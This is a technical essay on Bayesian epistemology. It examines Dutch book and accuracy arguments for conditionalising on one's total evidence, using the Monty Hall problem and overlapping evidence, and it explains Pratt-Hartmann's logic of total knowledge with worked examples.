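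A bookmaker can profit from a contestant who mistakenly conditionalises on ¬b when door b opens and on ¬c when door c opens. Before any door opens, she buys a ticket from him that pays £6 if the prize is behind door a. His credence in a is 1/3, so he charges £2. Whichever door the host opens, the contestant's credence in a will rise to 1/2, and he will buy the ticket back for £3. He loses £1 wherever the prize is. The bookmaker doesn't need to know which door the host will open, so the book meets the restriction on what she may know.

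The contestant who conditionalises on K¬b or K¬c has credence 1/3 in a throughout, so this round trip costs him nothing. He does violate conditionalisation on ¬b, since his credence in a given ¬b is 1/2 but his credence in a after learning ¬b will be 1/3. Even so, the bookmaker cannot use Lewis's book to guarantee that he loses money. Suppose she sells him a £6 ticket on a, conditional on ¬b, for £3. If door b opens, she can buy it back for £2, and he loses £1. If door c opens, the ticket is still in force. It will pay £6 if the prize is behind a and refund £3 if the prize is behind b. His credences in these are now 1/3 and 2/3, so he values the ticket at £4. If the bookmaker buys it back at that price, he gains £1. If she leaves it with him, he gains £3 or breaks even.

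Pratt-Hartmann traces the difference to his assumption A2, which requires a proposition whose truth lets the bookmaker infer what the agent knows. The proposition ¬b does not meet this requirement, because if the prize is behind a, ¬b is true but the contestant may learn ¬c instead. K¬b meets it, because the rules ensure that a contestant who learns ¬b learns nothing else relevant. He calls the step from ¬b to K¬b "epistemic ascent". Most situations require a stronger statement about the agent's knowledge, which the next section discusses.

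### Overlapping evidence

The book against the first contestant works because ¬b and ¬c can both be true. Gallow shows that the same problem arises whenever an agent is certain to learn exactly one of two propositions, E₁ and E₂, that can both be true. If the agent learns E₁ and conditionalises on it, its credence in E₁ ∧ E₂ rises to p(E₁ ∧ E₂)/p(E₁), provided that it gave the conjunction some credence and was not already certain of E₁. If the agent learns E₂ instead, its credence in the conjunction rises for the same reason. A bookmaker who buys a ticket on the conjunction beforehand can therefore sell it back at a profit whichever proposition the agent learns.

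Another example, adapted from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), uses a die. Someone rolls a fair die out of a listener's sight and announces that the result is in either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, both announcements would be true, and the announcer picks one at random. A listener who conditionalises on the announced set will have credence 1/2 in "3 or 4" after either announcement, up from 1/3 beforehand. In the long run, only a third of the rolls that lead to each announcement are a 3 or a 4.

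Evidence also overlaps when an agent might learn nothing. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives the example of turning on a radio that may report rain in Singapore or produce only static. Suppose the station broadcasts only rain warnings and the listener has credence 0.4 in rain. A warning raises this to 1, but static leaves it at 0.4 if the listener treats static as no evidence. So the bookmaker buys a £1 ticket on rain from the listener for 40p beforehand. She sells it back for £1 after a warning, making 60p, or for 40p after static, breaking even. The listener is open to this weak Dutch book because they ignore the fact that static is more likely when there is no rain to report.

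Someone might doubt that these books are always fair. The contestant can see which door opens, but another agent might learn E₁ without learning that E₁ is its total evidence, and a bookmaker who knew which offer to make would then seem to know more than the agent. Gallow answers that the bookmaker needs only a disposition to make a certain offer when E₁ is the agent's total evidence. The agent is likewise disposed to adopt certain credences when E₁ is its total evidence, whether or not it can tell that it is, just as a person may be disposed to get a headache after eating MSG without being able to tell that they have eaten any.

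Hild's (1998) *The coherence argument against conditionalization* examines Dutch book arguments about changes in credence, and Gallow credits Hild with noticing that overlapping evidence brings conditionalisation into conflict with Reflection. Reflection is the principle that your present credence in H, given that your future credence in H will be r, should be r. Suppose the first contestant tries to obey both. He foresees that his credence in a will be 1/2 whichever door opens, so by Reflection it should be 1/2 already. He adopts that credence and divides the rest equally between b and c, giving 1/4 to each. But if he now conditionalises on ¬b, his credence in a will be (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and ¬c would have the same effect. So by Reflection his credence in a should already be 2/3, with 1/6 for each of the other doors. Repeating these steps raises it to 4/5, then 8/9, and so on.

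Each round doubles his odds on door a, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. The regress stops only at credence 1 or 0. A contestant who was certain from the start that his guess was right, or that it was wrong, would satisfy both principles and avoid the Dutch book, but he would have no grounds for either certainty.

However we describe what the contestant learned, he isn't conditionalising on it if his only two possible posteriors are both 1/2. Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that a model can represent a shift from a prior to a set of posteriors as conditioning if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. The contestant's shift fails this condition because his prior of 1/3 cannot be an average of those posteriors.

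### Conditionalising on having learned E

Let T(E) be the proposition that E is the agent's total evidence. T(E₁) and T(E₂) cannot both be true if E₁ and E₂ are different propositions, because only one proposition can be the strongest that the agent learns. At least one T(E) must be true if we count an agent that learns nothing as learning a tautology. So these propositions form a partition even when the Es overlap. Schoenfield sets out this argument and notes that it assumes that exactly one proposition captures each body of information the agent might receive.

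The theorem Lewis and Teller proved for partitions therefore applies to the T(E) propositions. Let p_E(H) be the credence in H that the agent plans to have when E is its total evidence. The agent will have this credence exactly when T(E) is true, so the bookmaker can use T(E) in place of ψ in Lewis's book. Her bets yield a sure profit if p_E(H) differs from p(H|T(E)).

This book works even against a contestant who makes the mistake with only one door. Suppose he plans to have credence 1/2 in a if door b opens, but the correct credence of 1/3 if door c opens. Before a door opens, the bookmaker pays him £2 for a ticket that pays £6 if a is true, on the condition that the bet is called off unless door b opens. She also sells him a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if door b opens. If door b does open, she sells him a £6 ticket on a for £3. He then loses £1 on the two bets on a and makes 50p on the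 other ticket, for a net loss of 50p. If door c opens, the conditional bet is called off and he loses the 50p he paid for the other ticket.

The converse theorem carries over in the same way, with T(E) in place of ψ. The only plan that is safe from Dutch books is therefore

p_E(H) = p(H|T(E)) = p(H ∧ T(E)) / p(T(E)),

where every T(E) has a credence above zero. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, calls this rule auto-epistemic conditionalisation and credits the Dutch book result to Hild. It also ends the regress, because the credences p(H|T(E)), weighted by the agent's credences in the T(E) propositions, always average out to p(H).

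Hild reworked the argument by replacing the usual condition about a game against a bookmaker with a principle of rational choice, which he calls a Diachronic Sure Thing Principle. The argument no longer assumes that the values of separate bets add up, so someone who distrusts the betting set-up still has a reason to consider its conclusion.

Schoenfield reaches the same rule without any bets, by asking which plan will bring the agent's credences closest to the truth. Schoenfield measures closeness with a strictly proper score, on which an agent with probabilistic credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used such scores in 2006 to prove that the plan to conditionalise has the highest expected accuracy. Schoenfield points out that their proof requires the possible evidence to form a partition and the agent to be certain that whatever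 it learns will be true. Both conditions hold exactly when the agent is certain, for each E it might learn, that E is true if and only if T(E) is.

To drop the conditions, Schoenfield calculates a plan's expected accuracy by summing its scores over the cases where the agent *learns* each E, rather than where E is *true*. The sum then runs over the T(E) propositions, which form a partition, so by Greaves and Wallace's theorem, adopting p(H|T(E)) maximises expected accuracy. We can check this for the contestant's credence in a, using squared distance from the truth as the penalty. A credence of 1/2 always has a penalty of 1/4. A credence of 1/3 has a penalty of 4/9 if the prize is behind a and 1/9 if it is not, which gives a lower expected penalty of 2/9.

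The Dutch book result and the accuracy result support each other less than they might seem to, because both compare plans that assign one set of credences to each T(E). Someone who thinks a rational agent should choose among other kinds of plans could reject both results.

### When conditionalising on E is enough

Conditionalising on T(E) requires the agent to have credences about how it will come by its evidence. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* (2003) distinguishes a naive space of possibilities, which describes only the world, from a sophisticated one that also describes what the agent observes. In the Monty Hall problem, the naive space has three possibilities and the sophisticated space has the four in the first table. Listing what the agent might observe is often much harder than this. In van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin example, which the paper discusses, a lost soldier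 hears from headquarters by radio that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in a particular part of it. Before the call, she could hardly have had a credence about every message that headquarters might send.

Statisticians who work with missing data have an exact condition for when an agent can ignore T(E), called coarsening at random. The name comes from a model in which one possibility is actual and a mechanism "coarsens" it by revealing to the agent only a set of possibilities that contains it. The condition is that the mechanism is equally likely to reveal E in every possibility where E is true.

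The proof takes two lines. Suppose that T(E) has the same probability k in every possibility in which E is true, and that the agent learns only truths. Then p(T(E)) = k·p(E), and for any possibility w in which E is true,

p(w|T(E)) = k·p(w) / (k·p(E)) = p(w|E).

If the agent is more likely to learn E in some of these possibilities than in others, the two rules disagree.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the structure of the evidence guarantees this condition only when the possible pieces of evidence never overlap. If the agent might learn either of two overlapping pieces of evidence, and there are no others, the condition can't hold for both unless the agent's credence in the overlap is 0 or 1. The contestant in the Monty Hall problem is in this position.

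A host with a bias makes this easy to see. Let q now be the probability that the host opens door b when the prize is behind a. If the prize is behind c, the host has to open door b. The contestant's credence in a after door b opens should therefore be

p(a|T(¬b)) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q),

and by the same reasoning it should be (1 − q)/(2 − q) after door c opens.

| q | Credence in a after b opens | Credence in a after c opens |
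|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Conditionalising on ¬b gives 1/2, which is correct only if q = 1. A host with that bias opens door b whenever the rules allow it. But such a host opens door c only if the prize is behind b, so when door c opens, the contestant should be certain that his guess was wrong, whereas conditionalising on ¬c would still give 1/2. No value of q makes the naive answer right for both doors. (Switching is never worse than staying, whatever q is, because no credence in the table exceeds 1/2.)

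The same formulas apply to a contestant who has no credences about the host. Gallow works out which pairs of planned credences in the overlap avoid a Dutch book when an agent will learn one of two overlapping propositions. Given the contestant's prior credences, these are exactly the pairs that the formulas produce as q runs from 0 to 1. To avoid a Dutch book, this contestant must update *as if* the host had some particular bias, but any bias will do. A contestant who does have credences about the host must use the pair that fits them.

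Overlapping evidence is sometimes harmless. Suppose that the host ignores the contestant's guess and opens, at random, one of the two doors without the prize, which may be the contestant's own door. The possible evidence is now ¬a, ¬b or ¬c, and each pair overlaps. But wherever the prize is, the host reveals each of the two true propositions with probability 1/2. The condition therefore holds, and a contestant who sees door b open should have credence 1/2 in a. The original contestant has the same prior credences about the prize and sees the same empty space behind door b, but should have a different credence in a because his host follows a different rule.

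Grünwald and Halpern also describe a general procedure that satisfies the condition. Someone chooses one of several instruments independently of the state of the world, and each instrument partitions the possibilities. For example, an agent might toss a coin to decide whether to read the barometer or the thermometer. "The barometer has fallen" and "the temperature is below zero" overlap, but the agent can safely conditionalise on whichever one it learns. It could not safely do so if a friend chose the instrument after looking at both.

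Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), argues that, strictly speaking, an agent may condition on new information only if its probability model includes a protocol, meaning a set of rules for what the agent will learn. He warns that an agent who conditions on whatever comes along without a protocol is open to paradox and perhaps to manipulation by those who supply the information. His example is a prisoner, Art, who knows that the authorities will execute one of three inmates and asks a guard to name one of the others who will go free. The puzzle has the same structure as Monty Hall, so the probability Art should then assign to his own execution depends on how the guard chooses between the two names when Art is the one condemned.

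A Bayesian might reply that Art can average over his uncertainty about the guard. If he has no reason to think that the guard favours either name, his average value for q is 1/2 and his chance of execution stays at 1/3. Shafer objects that Art may have no evidence for that average, and would then have no good Bayesian argument at all. The betting interpretation of credence avoids this objection by assuming that the agent has a price for every ticket, including those on what the guard will say. That assumption is much stronger for T(E) than it was for rain. Shafer applies a weaker standard to everyday evidence, which rarely comes with a protocol. He accepts conditioning on E as a persuasive analogy if nothing has systematically biased the choice of information.

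### Three listeners

If conditionalising on E is safe in only some learning scenarios, an agent cannot decide how to respond to E from E and its prior credences alone. Gallow develops this point into an objection to the Dutch book argument itself.

An object in a psychologist's laboratory is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and a participant has credence 1/3 in each. Participants will learn only the object's shape, by touch, if the room is dark, and only its colour, by sight, if it is lit. Everyone who enters learns the same thing. A truthful friend who has already been inside makes one of three remarks to the participant: "you will learn that it is green or learn that it is blue", "you will learn that it is green or learn that it is spherical", or "you will learn that it is cubical or learn that it is spherical". Gallow assumes that none of these remarks changes the participant's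 credences about the object. The table gives the credence in "green sphere" that each listener needs to avoid a Dutch book, assuming that the room is equally likely to be lit or dark if the object is a green sphere.

| What the listener might learn | After learning "green" | After learning "spherical" |
|---|---|---|
| Green or blue | 1/2 | – |
| Green or spherical | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cubical or spherical | – | 1/2 |

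"Green" and "blue" form a partition, and so do "cubical" and "spherical". Listeners who expect to learn only about colour, or only about shape, must therefore conditionalise on what they learn. The listener who might learn "green" or "spherical" is in the contestant's position, because both are true of a green sphere. If this listener conditionalised on either piece of evidence, a bookmaker could use the Dutch book against overlapping evidence. So this listener and one who expected to learn only about colour must respond differently to learning just that the object is green, even if they started with the same credences about it.

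Gallow concludes that accepting the Dutch book argument commits us to a contrastive view of evidence, on which the force of a piece of evidence depends on what else the agent might have learned. Conditionalisation, as philosophers usually state it, uses only the prior credences and the evidence received, so the two conflict in the case of the three listeners. Gallow therefore thinks that the argument counts against conditionalisation when the propositions the agent might learn don't form a partition. Anyone who accepts the argument's premises and the possibility of the three listeners has to reject conditionalisation as a general rule.

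He finds the same conflict in Jeffrey's rule, which covers uncertain evidence. Suppose a brief touch or a dim glimpse will raise the participant's credence either in "green" or in "spherical", without making either certain. Jeffrey's rule will raise the credence in "green sphere" in both cases, so the bookmaker can use the same book. This participant cannot avoid the loss by conditionalising on the proposition that the touch or glimpse had a particular effect on their credences, because an agent that could do that would not need Jeffrey's rule.

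### Replies to Gallow

David Christensen rejects the premise that rational agents are never open to Dutch books over time. On his view, a series of bets that loses money shows no fault in beliefs the agent held at different times. This lets him keep ordinary conditionalisation for all three listeners, but he needs another argument for it.

A defender of auto-epistemic conditionalisation can accept Gallow's example and deny that it makes the force of evidence mysterious. The listeners have the same credences about the object but different credences about what they will learn. Conditional on the object being a green sphere, the listener who expects to learn its colour has credence 1 in learning "green", while the listener who might learn either "green" or "spherical" has credence 1/2. Once the agent's prior credences include its credences in the T(E) propositions, they determine the response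 to each T(E) without further reference to alternatives. The alternatives matter only because they affect how likely the agent was to learn E in each possible case, as with the two hosts.

Gallow objects that this rule cannot apply to the cases its defenders designed it for. He defines an agent's total evidence as the strongest proposition that experience makes it rational to be certain of. When evidence overlaps, T(E) is stronger than E. So if it is rational for the agent to become certain of T(E), E was not its total evidence.

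Schoenfield avoids this conclusion by distinguishing between the information an agent receives from the world and what it then works out for itself. An ideal agent that learns P becomes certain of everything P entails, even though it received only P from the world. Schoenfield argues that the agent can likewise form the proposition T(P), that it has received P, and conditionalise on that. The comparison with entailment is not exact, because P does not entail T(P), so the agent needs access to a fact about itself as well as skill in reasoning.

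Zendejas Medina supports this point with a poker example. Before the next card, a player may rightly judge that the best plan is to raise if they turn out to hold the best hand. If they do hold it but cannot tell, they are not required to raise. Likewise, conditionalising on T(E) may be the best plan for cases in which T(E) is true, but an agent that has learned E without learning T(E) need not carry it out. The Monty Hall solution still holds, because the contestant can see which door opens. A later section describes how to check whether other agents can tell what they have learned.

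Others reply that the possible pieces of evidence never overlap. Lewis described each as a proposition specifying one complete course of experience, and different courses exclude each other. This description fits the contestant's evidence. He sees the host open door b, so his evidence is "the host opened door b" and not merely ¬b, and ordinary conditionalisation on that evidence gives 1/3. Gallow doubts that the description fits people's evidence in general. Someone who looks at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible but does not learn that exactly 1,157 stars are in view. An ideal observer might learn the number, but it would be irrational for an ordinary one to become certain of it without counting. Even if all evidence did exclude its alternatives, an agent might not know this, and might reasonably believe that it could learn something or learn nothing.

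An internalist about evidence can reply that an agent that learns E always learns T(E) too, which would make the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Gallow answers that the friend's three remarks still give the participant overlapping information, so the same problem arises at that earlier step. The internalist has a good response, since "my friend said that I would learn green or blue" rules out the friend having made either of the other remarks instead. But Gallow also gives cases in which people seem unable to tell what their evidence is, and these are harder for the internalist to explain.

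Even Lewis's full descriptions of experience can overlap. Gallow gives the example of two people whose experiences of sight, touch, taste and smell are identical, but only one of whom can hear. Everything in the description of the deaf person's experience is also true of the other's, so the descriptions exclude each other only if the first includes a clause to the effect that there was nothing more. A program that records its sensor readings has the same problem, because a list of readings is compatible with any longer list that contains it. To conditionalise on T(E), the program must be able to state that its list is complete.

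## Writing "this is all I know" in the agent's own language

The bookmaker needs a sentence that specifies both what the agent knows and what it doesn't. Let p be the proposition that the barometer has fallen, q the proposition that it is raining at the coast, and Kp the statement that the agent knows p. Kp is true whether the agent knows only p or knows both p and q, so Halpern and Lakemeyer, in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, read K as "knows at least".

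The agent could try to describe its knowledge completely by adding what it does not know. Aucher and Belle (2015) observe in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing on Planet Kripke* that K can fully specify an agent's beliefs only if the description also includes its non-beliefs. This is easy in a language with only two propositions, p and q. The sentence Kp ∧ ¬Kq ∧ ¬K¬q describes an agent that knows the barometer has fallen and has no information about the coast. With twenty independent propositions, the description has to state that the agent has not ruled out any of the 524,288 combinations in which p is true.

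If the language has an unlimited supply of propositions, no finite sentence built with K alone can express "this is all I know". Any such sentence leaves some proposition r unmentioned. If the sentence can be true of an agent, it can also be true of an agent that knows r, because nothing in it depends on r. So it cannot imply that the agent doesn't know r.

Pratt-Hartmann therefore adds a second operator, TK, where TKψ means "my total knowledge is ψ". For an agent that collects its information one proposition at a time, the conjunction of everything it has collected is always a candidate for ψ. Pratt-Hartmann has to define TK so that TKψ is epistemically categorical, meaning that for every sentence χ in the language, TKψ logically implies either that the agent knows χ or that it does not. A true sentence of this kind would give the bookmaker what assumption A2 requires.

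### Knowledge as a set of worlds

In Pratt-Hartmann's model, a possible world specifies every fact that the agent's language can describe without mentioning the agent's knowledge. If the language had only p and q, there would be four worlds. The full language also has names, predicates and the quantifiers "every" and "some". Each object has exactly one name, which refers to it in every world.

A knowledge state is a non-empty set W of worlds, the ones that the agent cannot rule out. The actual world is always among them. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every world in W:

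Kφ is true in W if and only if φ is true in every member of W.

An agent that has read the barometer but heard nothing from the coast is in the state that contains the two worlds where p is true. It rains at the coast in only one of them, so Kp is true and Kq is false. If the friend phones to report rain, the agent rules out the dry world, and Kq becomes true too.

Since the actual world is in W, the agent knows only truths. Whether Kφ is true depends on the whole set W, not on which member is actual, so Kφ is true either throughout W or nowhere in it. An agent that knows φ therefore knows that it knows φ, and an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. Philosophers especially dispute whether real agents have the second ability, and a later section discusses their doubts. This ability is part of the model here, and several results below depend on it.

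### Defining TK

In *Total Knowledge*, Pratt-Hartmann starts from the idea that an agent's total knowledge is the strongest proposition it knows. The agent should know φ, and should know nothing that knowing φ does not imply. His formal definition restricts the second half of this idea to objective sentences, which contain neither K nor TK:

TKφ is true in W if and only if Kφ is true in W and, for every objective sentence χ that Kφ does not imply, Kχ is false in W.

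TKp is true in the state that contains both p-worlds, because the agent knows p and its consequences, such as "p or q", but doesn't know q, ¬q or anything else that goes beyond p. After the friend's call, the agent also knows q, which Kp does not imply, so TKp is false, although Kp is still true.

The definition would be circular if χ ranged over every sentence in the language, though that would seem more natural. To find out whether TKp is true in some state, we would have to check every sentence that Kp does not imply, and TKp itself may be one of them. To decide whether Kp implies TKp, we would already need to know in which states TKp is true. Sentences that contain TKp raise the same problem, because their truth depends on whether TKp is true.

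A less ambitious alternative would let χ contain K but not TK. Pratt-Hartmann calls sentences without TK "basic". This restriction removes the circularity, but it also makes it impossible to know p and nothing else. Let TK′ be the operator defined this way.

1. Kp does not imply q, since the barometer may fall, and the agent may know it, while the coast is dry. By the definition, TK′p implies ¬Kq.
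2. Kp does not imply ¬Kq either, since an agent may know both p and q. Because ¬Kq is a basic sentence, TK′p also implies ¬K¬Kq.
3. An agent that does not know q knows that it does not, so ¬Kq implies K¬Kq.
4. From lines 1 and 3, TK′p implies K¬Kq, which contradicts line 2.

No agent could satisfy TK′p, because it would have to be ignorant of q and also ignorant of that ignorance, which the model doesn't allow. If the language has infinitely many propositions, every basic sentence φ leaves some proposition unmentioned, and the same four lines, with that proposition in place of q, show that no state satisfies TK′φ. Yet an agent may surely have learned that the barometer has fallen and nothing more. The restriction to objective sentences allows for this. An agent whose total knowledge is p still knows that it doesn't know q, but that self-knowledge no longer counts as additional knowledge.

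### Two agents who differ only in self-knowledge

By definition, TKφ settles what the agent knows about objective matters. The agent knows an objective sentence χ if Kφ implies χ, and doesn't know χ otherwise. Because of the restriction, the definition doesn't cover sentences about the agent's own knowledge. The bookmaker needs to predict the agent's knowledge of those sentences too, because the agent has prices for tickets on them, and they may affect its other prices.

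In a purely propositional language, an agent's objective knowledge determines its self-knowledge. Halpern and Lakemeyer cite this as a well-known fact about introspective agents, and Pratt-Hartmann explains it by the fact that any K inside another K can be eliminated. For example, K(q ∨ Kp) is equivalent to Kq ∨ Kp, since an introspective agent is never in doubt about whether it knows p.

In a language with quantifiers, two agents can know exactly the same objective sentences but have different knowledge of their own ignorance. Pratt-Hartmann gives an example with an endless row of lamps, numbered from 0. In world w₀, only the odd-numbered lamps are on. For each i ≥ 1, world wᵢ is the same as w₀ except that lamp 2i is also on. The first agent cannot rule out any of these worlds, while the second has ruled out only w₀.

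Both agents know that each odd-numbered lamp is on, and neither knows of any even-numbered lamp that it is on. The second agent also knows that there is a lamp that is on without its knowing so, because every world it considers possible contains one extra lamp. The first agent doesn't know this, since in w₀ every lamp that is on is one it knows about. The sentence on which they differ is

∃x(x is on ∧ ¬K(x is on)).

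The second agent will pay the full £1 for a ticket on this sentence, but the first will pay less if it gives w₀ any credence.

To see that their objective knowledge is the same, take any objective sentence that the second agent knows. It is true in w₁, w₂, w₃ and all the later worlds. Being finite, it names only finitely many lamps, so some world wᵢ has an extra lamp that the sentence does not name. In both w₀ and wᵢ there are infinitely many unnamed lamps that are on and infinitely many that are off. We can therefore turn w₀ into wᵢ by exchanging the numbers of unnamed lamps, which cannot affect whether the sentence is true. It follows that the sentence is true in w₀ as well, and the first agent also knows it. (The first agent's objective knowledge is trivially included in the second's, since the second has ruled out more.)

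So if TKφ settled only objective knowledge, a bookmaker who knew TKφ was true might be unable to tell these two agents apart, and would then misprice at least one ticket.

### TK settles all of the agent's knowledge

Pratt-Hartmann proves that this never happens when TKφ is true. His Theorem 4 is the result the bookmaker needs:

For any sentences φ and ψ, either TKφ implies Kψ or TKφ implies ¬Kψ.

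Here ψ may contain K and TK, nested to any depth. He proved the result in 2000 for sentences ψ that do not contain TK, and the 2008 paper removed that restriction.

The proof starts from the fact that names are interchangeable. If we swap two names everywhere in a sentence, and swap the corresponding objects in every world, then whatever was true remains true. Suppose all the agent knows is φ, "lamp 3 is on, and so is at least one other lamp". φ doesn't mention lamp 8, so if Kφ implied that lamp 8 was on, it would have to imply the same of every other lamp that φ doesn't mention. In fact, Kφ implies this only of lamp 3.

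We can therefore use the condition x = lamp 3, which doesn't contain K, to describe the lamps that this agent knows to be on. Pratt-Hartmann shows that such a description is always available for objective conditions, which are those that contain no K or TK. Given TKφ, for any objective condition there is an identity statement that is true of x exactly when the agent knows that x meets the condition. The statement can pick out some of the objects named in φ or in the condition, and it can include either all the other objects or none of them. (Conditions on several objects may also require descriptions such as "x and y are the same lamp".) These identity statements have the same truth value in every world, so the agent can't be ignorant of them.

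The next step is substitution. To find out whether the agent knows

∃x(x is on ∧ ¬K(x is on)),

we replace the part that contains K with its identity condition, which gives

∃x(x is on ∧ x ≠ lamp 3).

This sentence is objective, and φ implies it, so the agent knows it. An agent whose total knowledge is φ therefore knows that some lamp is on that it does not know to be on. If a sentence has several layers of K, we remove them one at a time, starting from the innermost, until what remains is objective. The definition of TK then determines whether the agent knows it.

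This method doesn't work directly on sentences that contain TK, because replacing one part with another inside TK can change the sentence's truth value even if both parts are true in every world the agent considers possible. If p is all the agent knows, then Kp and any logical truth ⊤ are both true in all these worlds. TK(Kp) is true, because knowing that you know p is equivalent to knowing p. But TK⊤ is false, since the agent knows more than logical truths.

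So Pratt-Hartmann treats each outermost TK, together with everything inside it, as a single unit. The sentence inside has fewer layers of TK than the whole, so he can assume by induction that the theorem already applies to it. From this he derives that two total-knowledge sentences are either equivalent or incompatible. TKφ therefore settles whether each unit is true of a given object, and by exchanging names as before, he can replace each unit with an identity condition. Once he has replaced them all, only K is left, and the earlier argument finishes the proof.

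The two agents with the endless row of lamps are not counterexamples, because neither has a sentence that expresses its total knowledge. Each agent knows, for every odd-numbered lamp, that it is on, but doesn't know this about any even-numbered lamp. A sentence φ names only finitely many lamps, and an agent whose total knowledge was φ would have to know this about either every unnamed lamp or none of them.

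Theorem 4 guarantees that the question of what the agent knows has an answer, but it doesn't give the bookmaker a way to calculate it. In the propositional case, she can check a finite list of worlds. With quantifiers, no general procedure can decide whether one sentence implies another, a difficulty Halpern and Lakemeyer mention when discussing the axioms of a related logic. This isn't a problem in the model, because the agent knows all the consequences of what it knows and we can allow the bookmaker the same ability.

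### What goes inside TK

Because φ can itself contain K and TK, it can describe both the world and the agent's own mind. According to Pratt-Hartmann's Theorem 5, the part about the agent's mind is always redundant, because for every sentence φ there is an objective sentence φ* such that TKφ and TKφ* are equivalent.

For instance, suppose an agent reports that its total knowledge is "the barometer has fallen, and I don't know whether it is raining at the coast", or p ∧ ¬Kq ∧ ¬K¬q. An agent whose total knowledge is p already knows all of this, by introspection. Conversely, an agent that knows all of this knows p. Pratt-Hartmann proves that, under these conditions, the two statements of total knowledge are equivalent, so the agent could have reported just p. The proof of Theorem 5 uses the same substitutions as before. Identity conditions replace the parts of φ that mention the agent's knowledge,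 and any remaining statements about what it does not know turn out to follow from TKφ*. (If no state satisfies TKφ, any contradiction will serve as φ*. The next section discusses such cases.)

The agent still has complete self-knowledge, but all of it follows from an objective sentence together with the fact that the agent knows nothing more. Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2016), in *A First-Order Logic of Probability and Only Knowing in Unbounded Domains*, give a simple example, using an operator that agrees with TK here. If all I know is that a or b has some property, then I know that something has the property and that I don't know what. They add that such an agent can act on its ignorance, say by asking a question. A program can therefore know the limits of its knowledge without storing a list of everything it doesn't know. It can store what it has learned about the world and infer what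 it doesn't know by assuming that it has learned nothing else.

Theorem 5 depends on perfect introspection. If an agent could be ignorant of q without knowing that it was, then "I don't know q" would add information to p, and an agent that knew both would have learned something that no objective sentence expresses.

Pratt-Hartmann also proves that TKφ is equivalent to TK(TKφ), so an agent following his advice needs to step from ψ to TKψ only once. Without this equivalence, an agent that conditions on "ψ is all I know" because ψ alone leaves something out might seem to need to condition on "all I know is that ψ is all I know" for the same reason, and so on without end. When he first proposed the operator, he thought the equivalence reasonable but allowed that intuitions about it may be uncertain.

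### An example with two propositions

With only p and q in the language, we can list every knowledge state. There are four worlds, so there are fifteen non-empty sets. By Theorem 5, an objective sentence is enough to describe each one.

| Worlds the agent can't rule out | Statements of total knowledge |
|---|---|
| One | TK(p ∧ q), TK(p ∧ ¬q), TK(¬p ∧ q), TK(¬p ∧ ¬q) |
| Two | TKp, TK¬p, TKq, TK¬q, TK(p ↔ q), TK(p ↔ ¬q) |
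| Three | TK(p ∨ q), TK(p ∨ ¬q), TK(¬p ∨ q), TK(¬p ∨ ¬q) |
| Four | TK⊤ |

For a satisfiable objective sentence ψ, the knowledge state that makes TKψ true is the set of all worlds where ψ is true. A smaller set would give the agent further objective knowledge, and a larger one would include a world where ψ is false.

The agent's credences must cover both the world and its own knowledge. Each world belongs to eight of the fifteen states, so there are 32 combinations of a world and a state containing it. Most of them get credence zero in the following story. The agent is certain to read the barometer at noon. Its friend will try to telephone if it is raining at the coast, with an even chance of getting through, and will not call if it is dry. K and TK refer to what the agent knows at noon, and the table shows its credences in the morning.

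| Barometer | Coast | Friend's call | Total knowledge at noon | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | Rain | Gets through | TK(p ∧ q) | 0.20 |
| Fell | Rain | None | TKp | 0.20 |
| Fell | Dry | None | TKp | 0.10 |
| Did not fall | Rain | Gets through | TK(¬p ∧ q) | 0.05 |
| Did not fall | Rain | None | TK¬p | 0.05 |
| Did not fall | Dry | None | TK¬p | 0.40 |

Suppose that at noon the barometer has fallen and the telephone has not rung. The agent's total knowledge is p, so TKp is true. The morning credence in TKp was 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and the part of it with rain at the coast was 0.20. The agent's new credence in q should therefore be

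p(q|TKp) = 0.20/0.30 = 2/3.

If the agent conditioned on p instead, its credence in q would be 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Conditioning on Kp would give the same result, because the agent is certain to read the barometer and so knows p exactly when p is true. Both p and Kp are compatible with the friend having called, but by noon the agent knows that she hasn't, which is evidence that the coast is dry.

| Total knowledge at noon | Credence in q given ψ | Given Kψ | Given TKψ |
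|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| ¬p ∧ q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬p | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/9 |

The agent's language has no sentence about telephone calls and doesn't need one, because TKp implies ¬Kq. Given the agent's morning credences, ¬Kq is evidence that it is dry at the coast. The agent can use this evidence only if those credences connect its own knowledge to the weather. An agent with no view about how likely it was to hear of rain could write TKp but would have no price for tickets on it.

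A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent that has these morning credences but plans to condition on Kp. In the morning she buys a ticket from the agent for £2 that pays £3 if q is true, and the bet is called off unless TKp is true. She also sells the agent a ticket for 12p that pays 40p if TKp is true. If TKp is true at noon, the agent has credence 0.8 in q, and she sells it a £3 ticket on q for £2.40. The agent then loses 40p on the two bets on q, whether or not q is true, and makes 28p on the other ticket, for a net loss of 12p. If TKp is false, the agent loses the 12p it paid for that ticket.

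To make the noon offer, the bookmaker must be able to tell that TKp is true without knowing more than the agent does. The model guarantees that she can, because whenever TKψ is true, it is true throughout the agent's knowledge state. The agent therefore knows it, and so does a bookmaker who shares the agent's information.

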